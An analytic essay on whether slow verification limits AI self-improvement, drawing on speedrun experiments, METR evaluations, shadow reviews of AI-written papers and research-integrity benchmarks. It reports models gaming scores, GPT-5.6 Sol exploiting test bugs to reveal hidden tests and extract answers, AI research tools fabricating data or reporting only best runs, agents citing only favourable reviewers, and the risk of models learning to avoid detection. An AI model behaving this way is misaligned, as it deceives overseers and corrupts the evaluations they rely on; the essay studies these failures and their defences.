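In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested on a larger scale how much judgment still matters when every model is judged by the same score. Elie Bakouch and the company gave 18 models the step-counting task in 153 runs without internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days on eight H200 processors, closing 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920, GPT-5.6 Sol 3,042 and Kimi K2.7 3,240. Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead whether Prime Intellect gave all the models the same amount of time, the same number of experiments or the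 same limit on how much text they could write.

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, but the best ones stood out for how they ran their experiments. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of methods after one bad run, or took their own programming errors as proof that an idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helpful together. Prime Intellect could run only a few repeats, and two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but the gap between 2,726 and 3,240 steps is far too large to be luck.

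This is the best evidence against the strong version of the reply, which says that nobody needs to judge the ideas. All 18 models had the same perfectly clear goal, and the ones with better research judgment got much further on the same number of experiments. But the judgment came from AI models, and newer models had more of it, so the result doesn't support the view that a lack of judgment will hold AI research back for long. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether that is because of the models or the task.

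### From small models to large ones

A developer wants its changes to work in a frontier model, but the speedrun's model is far smaller. Some improvements do transfer to larger models. Muon, an optimiser that a contributor invented for the speedrun, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other improvements probably won't transfer. The speedrun's maintainer, who reviewed the agents' changes for METR, called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. Anthropic has also had trouble transferring a method that its agents found in a small test setting.

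Small experiments can also understate an algorithm's value. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that, among algorithms from 2012 to 2023, efficiency gains grew as models scaled up. Small experiments might reject some of these algorithms. A change that increases compute use by 1 percent in a small model but cuts it by 30 percent in a large one would never pass the first stage of a cascade. A score-guided search at small scale therefore tends to miss the changes that matter most for a successor, unless it measures how the benefit changes with model size.

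Whether this matters depends on the kind of change. A faster routine that computes the same result can go straight into a large model, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour and the developer can time it on the real hardware. AlphaEvolve's Gemini routine is an example. METR also expects some frontier work to be cheap to check, including improvements to post-training and inference. New architectures, optimisers and data recipes for the main training run are expensive to check, because their effect on a frontier model may not show until a developer has spent millions of dollars on computing power.

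The available remedy is to retest the most promising changes in successively larger runs. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 changes at $20 each, the best 30 at $2,000 each and the best 3 at $200,000 each. The total cost is $680,000, and the last three runs account for 88 percent of it. If an AI system proposed ten times as many changes and the later stages stayed the same, the total would rise by $180,000, but the developer would still learn the large-scale effect of only three changes. To learn more, the developer would have to pay for more large runs or get better at predicting their results from small ones.

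### Noise, memory and missing requirements

A score can mislead even at the scale of the experiment. The simplest cause is chance, because a search that keeps the best result will favor lucky runs. In METR's experiment, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but all of it was noise. METR discovered this by rerunning every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

To claim a record under Prime Intellect's rules, a model had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand attempts. A lucky pass becomes much more likely when a model tests many recipes, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in METR's experiment. If a model submitted 650 recipes that only matched the target, there would be a 48 percent chance that at least one passed such a test by luck. In practice,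 models save the eight runs for candidates that have already done well, which lowers the risk. Each confirmation takes eight times the compute of a single run, which is practical when a run takes minutes but infeasible for a frontier model.

Agents can reduce this cost by studying the noise. Prime Intellect gave the models a slightly too large estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the model measured it independently. In 42, the model also worked out that comparing two recipes from the same random starting point removes most of the noise, which let it detect smaller differences for the same money. These runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Verification needs improvements like these to keep up with a self-improvement loop.

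An agent can also score well by remembering solutions from its training data. When METR started agents from an older speedrun record, it found that they had already seen later solutions in training. Starting from the newest record fixes this, but that code already contains work by AI agents, which makes further gains harder to find and harder to compare with human ones. Zhang and colleagues added Polyglot to their tests because SWE-bench is so popular that its problems are probably in training data.

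Finally, the test may leave out something people care about. SWE-bench Verified counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. In a March 2026 study listed in its *Notes*, METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches from recent agents. If the same share held for the Darwin Gödel Machine, its score of 50 percent would mean that about 25 percent of its patches were fit to use. The search selected for passing tests, so nobody knows whether the share of usable patches rose or fell during the search. Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic notes that models often can't reach 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

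The fix is for someone who knows the work to review the changes that pass. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas fit to merge. Counting only those ideas, the speed-up falls from 1.5 to about 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and from 1 to about 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5. One person can quickly review ten changes, but reviewing thousands would bring back the human bottleneck that the score was supposed to remove.

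### When agents game the score

Some of the changes the maintainer rejected came close to cheating. Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end of the schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both tricks save time in the contest but would not help someone whose goal was a good model.

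In METR's tests in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. METR counts as cheating any exploit of a bug in the test environment and any strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways.

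| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the gap comes entirely from a decision about scoring. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. Without a robust score, METR relied on its judgment of other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

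A developer that used such a score to choose between successors could easily pick the one that is better at cheating. Suppose one candidate has an honest horizon of 15 hours and never cheats, while another has an honest horizon of 11 hours and exploits every bug it can find. An automatic loop that didn't detect the cheating would pick the second by a wide margin, then use it to build and test the next generation.

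Hidden tests are the usual defence, but the GPT-5.6 Sol case shows that hiding them in the agent's own environment isn't enough. The grader has to run somewhere the agent can't reach. Prime Intellect did this after models in its earlier runs had repeated a test until they got a lucky pass. It put the agents in a sandbox that could connect only to their own model, fixed the random starting points and froze the program that verified records. An AI monitor audited every run hourly until the company switched it off, after hundreds of reports had found no cheating. A few rules and some engineering seem to have solved the problem for a narrow task with one number to lower.

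The defence takes more work on the varied, long tasks that resemble real research, because someone has to build each environment and look for its weak points, which the agent will also look for. Discarding the runs in which a model cheated is simple but uses up scarce data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take a person 16 hours or more, and that excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no results on several of its informative long tasks.

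Misbehavior may also become harder to detect. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, and METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. But METR adds that a future model that misbehaves much less could have learned to avoid detection. A developer would then need evidence from outside the test, such as whether the successor's improvements keep working when other people use them, which takes longer to get than a score.

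## Tests of open-ended research and of judging it

Premise 4 is about open-ended research, which has no single measure of success, unlike the NanoGPT speedrun, where an agent has one number to lower. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model's personality consists of separate, adjustable traits has to decide which experiments would answer the question, when to give up on an approach and when the answer is good enough to publish. Testing AI on such research requires people who can judge the results, so the tests are slow and there are few of them.

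### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* credits the idea to co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

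Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The "Personas" question was whether researchers can measure and control a model's personality by changing its weights along separate traits. The "TabPFN" question was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when such a model became less accurate on new data, stay quiet when the data changed harmlessly, and exploit something particular to these models.

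Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and initially had five days to work. It had a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 for calls to the model and additional credit for graphics processors. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewer subagent, which saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline to six days and ask for a more readable final draft.

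The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of methods bizarre. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent instead offered an alarm that closely followed existing methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

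The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except the bug that people fixed.

Both authors also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents pursued them poorly. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but stopped after five hours because a quick test of one method looked promising. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist and never resumed the search, although it had more than a hundred hours left. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget.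 *ResearchGym*, a set of scored research tasks, found similar faults in an agent running on GPT-5, including impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses.

The TabPFN agent's decision to drop its signals was reasonable. Nguyen wrote that they don't work in his experience either. But the agent treated six failures as the answer to the question, when it should have looked for a seventh approach.

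### Finding a fault and acting on it

The agents had plenty of warning, since the reviewer subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. Africa complained that the five personality traits looked hand-picked, as the subagent had already said. On the TabPFN paper, the subagent raised Nguyen's main objection, that failing with six hand-designed statistics did not prove there was nothing to find.

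The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They ran more checks on their existing results, but neither started again with a different approach. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Finding a fault and acting on it are therefore separate abilities, and the verification argument deals mainly with finding faults. Here a verifier identified the central problem at little expense, but the research still didn't improve. The verifier was partly responsible. It listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, so the agents gave them all similar weight. It also mostly returned a "weak reject" where the human experts were far more negative. A weak reject suggests that another revision might be enough, when a strong reject would have suggested starting again.

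Kirgis and colleagues think these reviews may point to a way to make rapid progress. If AI can reliably judge research that it can't yet produce, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research. This would weaken premise 4, because research that now needs an expert's judgment could be scored automatically. But both papers the AI reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Giving the AI reviewer the two human papers would have been a simple test of whether it can recognise good work.

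Another AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was too generous and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, although their other reviewers disagreed. An agent that can choose which reviewer to believe can easily disregard unfavorable reviews.

### What two rejections can establish

Two cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Agents that could answer a third of such questions well would still fail both 44 percent of the time. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions, which could have biased them. Africa, for example, remarked in a side note that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also required each agent to produce a paper,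 which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result instead of admitting that it had no answer.

I doubt these biases explain the rejections. The scores were low, the reviewers gave specific reasons, and AI reviewers with no competing paper raised many of the same objections.

The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to see whether the model or the software had caused the earlier problems. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It started testing a candidate at larger scale only after spending most of the money. The result was similar, with experiments too small to support a conclusion and no new contribution. It did find a dataset with a real shift, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Kirgis and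 colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

How much this matters for takeoff depends on how much of AI development resembles these questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents that fail at open-ended research could still speed up most of the work.

### When AI papers pass review

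An AI system has already passed a version of this test. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 generated research papers from start to finish, and three of them went to anonymous reviewers at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's creators withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. But people did much of the judging. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) points out that people picked the three papers by hand from 256 candidates because AI judges were often unreliable.

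Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the results, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. At that rate, if each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, they would have only 12 or 13 in common, about twice as many as if they had chosen at random.

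A developer can exploit this luck by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. The noise matters less for the two shadow evaluations because neither paper was borderline.

Reviewers who see only the finished paper may also miss how the results were produced. Library Learning Space reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined AI Scientist-v2 and a similar tool, Agent Laboratory. Both tools had made up data, and had run experiments several times but reported only the best outcome.

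Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, tested seven models on 33 tasks that cannot be completed honestly. In one task, the data file contains column headings but no data. The only correct response is to report the problem and stop. In 36 of the 231 runs (15.6 percent), the model committed explicit misconduct, such as presenting invented data as real. The paper's headline rate of 34.2 percent also includes runs in which the method was poor but the model did nothing dishonest. Neither figure is an estimate of how often AI misbehaves in ordinary research, because every task was designed to be impossible to complete honestly.

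Misconduct varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed it on one task and Kimi 2.5 on twelve. No model tuned its method on the test data or reported only the favourable metrics. But when the data were missing, all seven generated synthetic data, though some disclosed it. Without the instructions that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 percent, but the models generated synthetic data just as often.

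In several of these failures, the model first correctly identified a problem. Kimi noticed a sudden jump in a series of flame speeds that contradicted the expected physics. It then split the data at the jump and presented the two parts as different kinds of combustion, without considering that the jump might be a measurement error. Gemini noticed that a retailer's advertising budget depended on its earlier sales, which makes it hard to tell whether advertising raises sales. It ran a simpler analysis anyway and reported a return of about 1,099 percent.

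*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* also separates recognising a problem from handling it. Across 18 model variants, those that were poor at classifying research requests did at least as well as the others at making decisions about concrete research material. Under the greatest pressure, models failed about a third of the decisions that tested their integrity, and neither larger size nor better reasoning reliably reduced the failures.

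The agents in the shadow evaluations were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught all five. The agents in these evaluations could also finish their task honestly by reporting a negative result, whereas in Yang and colleagues' tasks the only honest option was to quit. A developer that relies on thousands of agents would still have to run such checks, because a fabricated result can look like a real one until someone traces it back to the data.

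### Predicting which idea will work

Predicting which of two ideas will perform better in an experiment is a measurable part of research taste. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict, without seeing the results, which idea had won on more benchmarks, and gave it a tool that finds and summarises related papers. On 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, the trained system was right 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent without that training.

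The system judged each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and contradictory answers counted as wrong. A model that guessed independently each time would therefore score 25 percent instead of 50.

As a human baseline, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas of language processing, five to a pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. The trained system scored 64.4 percent on the same pairs. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 60.0 percent, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues used the same 45 pairs to pick the best researchers.

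The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs and the best researchers by only two. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each judgment, so the test poorly represents the judgment of someone who has worked on a problem for months. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that human experts can reliably tell what will work and AI can't. Mathematically complex but ineffective ideas often misled the experts.

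Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model (8 billion parameters) on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It beat GPT-5, which had received no special training, on language tasks, but the advantage disappeared on other subjects, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties. The table gives the main results from both groups.

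| Test | Judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 45 language-processing pairs | Majority of five researchers | 48.9% |
| The same 45 pairs | Best researcher on each topic | 60.0% |
| The same 45 pairs | Trained GPT-4.1 system | 64.4% |
| 1,585 pairs from several fields of AI | Trained GPT-4.1 system | 77.0% |
| 33 pairs with an unpublished idea | Trained GPT-4.1 system | 63.6% |
| 869 language-processing pairs | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 77.1% |
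| The same 869 pairs | GPT-5 | 61.1% |
| 705 pairs from other subjects | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 45.7% |
| The same 705 pairs | GPT-5 | 46.0% |

The 33 unpublished pairs most resemble the choice a developer faces. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. A judge that is right 64 percent of the time before that work begins could save researchers a good deal of time. But with only 33 pairs, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Also, if most of the new ideas failed, a rule that always picked the baseline would have scored well too.

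An accuracy of 64 percent on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between score and true quality (r in the earlier selection formula), and 77 percent corresponds to about 0.75. Either would be useful for choosing among hundreds of ideas. But the published pairs are not a random sample, because they include only ideas good enough for someone to develop and report. An agent's own list will also include hopeless ideas and perhaps a few very unusual ones.

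Such judges may also go out of date. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy from 45.0 to only 53.7 percent, and Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because it lacked recent knowledge. Good predictions can reduce the number of experiments a developer runs, but if a self-improvement loop moves into unfamiliar methods, the developer will have to run new experiments to give the judge results to learn from.

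A model can also predict correctly without giving a sensible reason. Mule and colleagues rewarded some models for reaching the right answer after writing out an argument. One version stopped giving arguments and still predicted well. Another gave superficial arguments, such as claiming that one idea was more recent even when the descriptions contained no dates. A developer could use such a model to rank ideas, but would learn little from it about how to fix an idea that failed.

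All these tests supply both ideas and the measure of success, so they don't test the ability to decide what the candidates should be. Chen and colleagues treat that decision as a separate problem from verification.

### Claude's next step against the researcher's

Anthropic describes research as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Its essay "When AI builds itself" includes a test of the last of these skills, which saanyaojha describes in *The Capitalist's Conscience*. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone somewhat off course. Claude models saw each session up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate judge, also a Claude model, compared each proposal with what the person did next.

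The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal to the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's proposal 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These preferences do not establish that the models' proposals led to better results.

The test favoured the models because it used only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. Even a weaker chess player will often find a better move when shown only a stronger player's mistakes. So the 64 percent figure doesn't mean that Mythos Preview generally chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. To test that, Anthropic would also have to include moments when the researcher had chosen well and measure how often the model would have chosen worse.

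The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, because both figures cover the same kind of moment at different dates. With 129 cases, the 13-point difference is about twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A Claude judge might still prefer the style or habits of newer Claude models, and Zenil and his co-authors found some evidence that models in the same family make similar mistakes. Researchers could rule out such a preference by judging the proposals without knowing their source, and carrying out a sample of the proposals would be even more convincing.

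The result seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which agents kept pursuing an unpromising approach for days, but the two tests required different things. Anthropic had already found the moment at which something was going wrong, so the model only had to suggest the next step. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to notice for themselves that they should change direction, and then abandon their own work.

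### Progress with unreliable judges

One objection is that these tests set too high a standard. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about many papers, and experts predicted the outcome of experiments no better than chance, yet machine learning has advanced quickly. Science can advance without every judgment being right, because other researchers try to use published results and drop those that fail. An AI research community could work the same way.

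This is a good argument against the view that progress requires a reliable judge at every step. It is less useful for estimating the speed of progress, because the correction comes from later work, which takes time and experiments. AI agents could do much of that work faster than people, but when a result has to be tested in a large training run, correcting a mistake takes as long as the run.

The correction also depends on having judges who make different mistakes. Suppose each committee recognises half of the good papers it sees. A good paper sent to three independent committees in turn has an 87.5 percent chance of being accepted by at least one. If the three committees are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the chance could stay near 50 percent. Human science already has some of this independence because rival groups have different training and tastes. A company that runs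 thousands of copies of its best model would have to create it deliberately.

Later work also cannot show whether an idea was good if nobody tests it, as with the two methods that the Personas agent planned but never tried.

### Gains that a rejection hides

Pass-or-fail grading can make steady improvement look like no improvement. Suppose a paper needs 4 points out of 6 for acceptance, and each new model's papers score half a point higher than the previous model's. If the first model's papers score 1 point, the first six models would all fail and the seventh would pass. Someone who saw only the verdicts would report a long period without progress and then a sudden breakthrough.

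A pass-or-fail measure counts both sets of pilot runs for the shadow evaluations as failures, although the second set was better. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 on both questions without extended reasoning. Those agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the authors. With extended reasoning, the same model produced better literature reviews, clearer writing and a few minor findings that interested the authors. One finding was that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more broadly.

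The two rejections are therefore some evidence of what Opus 4.8 could do, but almost none of how fast AI is improving at open-ended research. The scores for each criterion are more informative, and would be more so if the same reviewers graded several generations of models without knowing which was which. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. But the Personas paper is already public, so a future model may have had access to the answer. Every new round of testing will need unpublished work and experts willing to spend days grading.

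## Records from inside AI companies

If slow checking holds back AI research, the delay should be visible at companies that already use AI for most of their programming. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR found no sign of a general slowdown and concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before. But it based this finding on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and the verification argument is mostly about work that is hard to check.

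### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and internal surveys. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI progress helped collect and analyse the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's effort equalled the work of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

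The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The table shows how the result depends on the data and method.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
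| METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would inflate the ratio, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

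METR's estimate is higher than the one in the system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the released models alone, one could argue that the rate of progress changed only in a single jump with Claude Mythos. The evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

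Judging from everything METR saw, most of its staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. METR had reason to expect a smaller increase. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The estimate deserves more trust because the team reached it against its own expectations, but the team still disagrees internally, and outsiders can't see most of what changed its mind.

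Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. The report is an independent analysis of the company's own measurements, which is better evidence than the company's word but weaker than a measurement that others can repeat.

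A doubled pace also doesn't show that the pace is still rising, as an intelligence explosion requires. Suppose Anthropic jumped to 1.9 times its old pace in October 2025 and stayed there. After a year, it would have made as much progress as in 1.9 years at the old pace. It would have made the same progress if its pace had risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old one, but it would end the year moving much faster and still speeding up. An average over the year can't distinguish the two cases. However, METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

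### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration today, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If "acceleration" means the increase over the old pace, and the pace has doubled, then AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, that figure falls to 1.24.

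The timing complicates this estimate, because METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled at once and then held steady, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded. Rodriguez gives a version of this account in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, arguing that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. This is plausible, since a breakthrough can raise the score once without permanently raising the rate of progress. But the growth and the fading would have to match by coincidence, unless the total pace has been rising. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning that would help readers judge this account.

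Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People therefore still make many of the judgments that have no automatic test. The doubling shows that a company can go considerably faster while people continue to make those judgments, but it can't show that a self-improvement loop would work without them.

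### An index of checkable tasks

METR gives the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration. METR is also less certain about how the acceleration affects broader, less well-specified tasks. The index covers only the work a model can do, while the verification argument is about the research that produced the model.

Anthropic's researchers do a lot of work that no benchmark measures, such as deciding which projects to drop and which of two methods deserves a large training run. These decisions affect the next model's score, so the index captures them indirectly. If research as a whole goes twice as fast, then by Amdahl's law the parts that have not sped up took at most half of the original time. The limit is 77 percent for a 1.3-times speedup and 33 percent for a 3-times speedup. Hard-to-verify research could therefore be a large share of the work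 without contradicting METR's finding, but it can't be nearly all of the work unless AI has sped it up too.

Even this limit applies only to research that raises scores on checkable tasks. Suppose a company splits its effort equally between abilities that tests can score, such as fixing bugs, and abilities that they can't, such as choosing a good research question. If AI doubles the rate of progress on the first and doesn't affect the second, the index will show a doubling, but average progress across both will be only 1.5 times as fast. The abilities that tests can't score could matter more for takeoff, because a successor that is excellent at fixing bugs but no better at choosing questions will speed up only part of the next round.

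Wei's verifier's law gives a reason to expect such a difference, since tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some direct evidence, warning that the tasks behind its time horizons are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR graded the work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

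AI agents can do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones and still improve at both equally fast. If an agent's time horizon on messy tasks is a tenth of its horizon on clean ones, and both double every four months, agents will reach any given horizon on messy tasks about 13 months later than on clean ones. That lag would delay an intelligence explosion but wouldn't make it slower once it began. To argue for a slower explosion, a sceptic would need evidence that the lag is growing.

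In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that AI completes much shorter tasks there. He writes that from June to October, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. This is the right kind of comparison, but four months is a short period, and staff may give messier tasks to a model as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement. The data also come from different companies than the one METR studied, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable detail.

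METR also lists evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. So although the focus on checkable tasks is a good reason to doubt the figure of 1.9, it doesn't establish that the true acceleration is smaller.

Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure on checkable tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described the problem in April, and METR published an update on it on 20 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. An automatic test can grade every answer correctly and still not show how much better one model is than another.

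### Looking for bottlenecks

METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Of these, experiment compute is the most relevant to verification, because developers use it to test whether their ideas work.

Human review and research judgment are not on the list. A bottleneck can slow research considerably without preventing progress, so the statement does not rule out the version of the verification argument in which verification only slows research. METR has limited confidence even in the narrower claim, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

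Zvi concludes that there is no clear bottleneck and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He grants that the estimates could be wrong or that AI companies could still run into bottlenecks. METR itself concludes only that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. Naam's objection applies to both conclusions, because he thinks tests that a machine can grade favour clear-cut tasks. On his view, METR could have measured Anthropic's progress perfectly and still learned little about how well AI does messy research.

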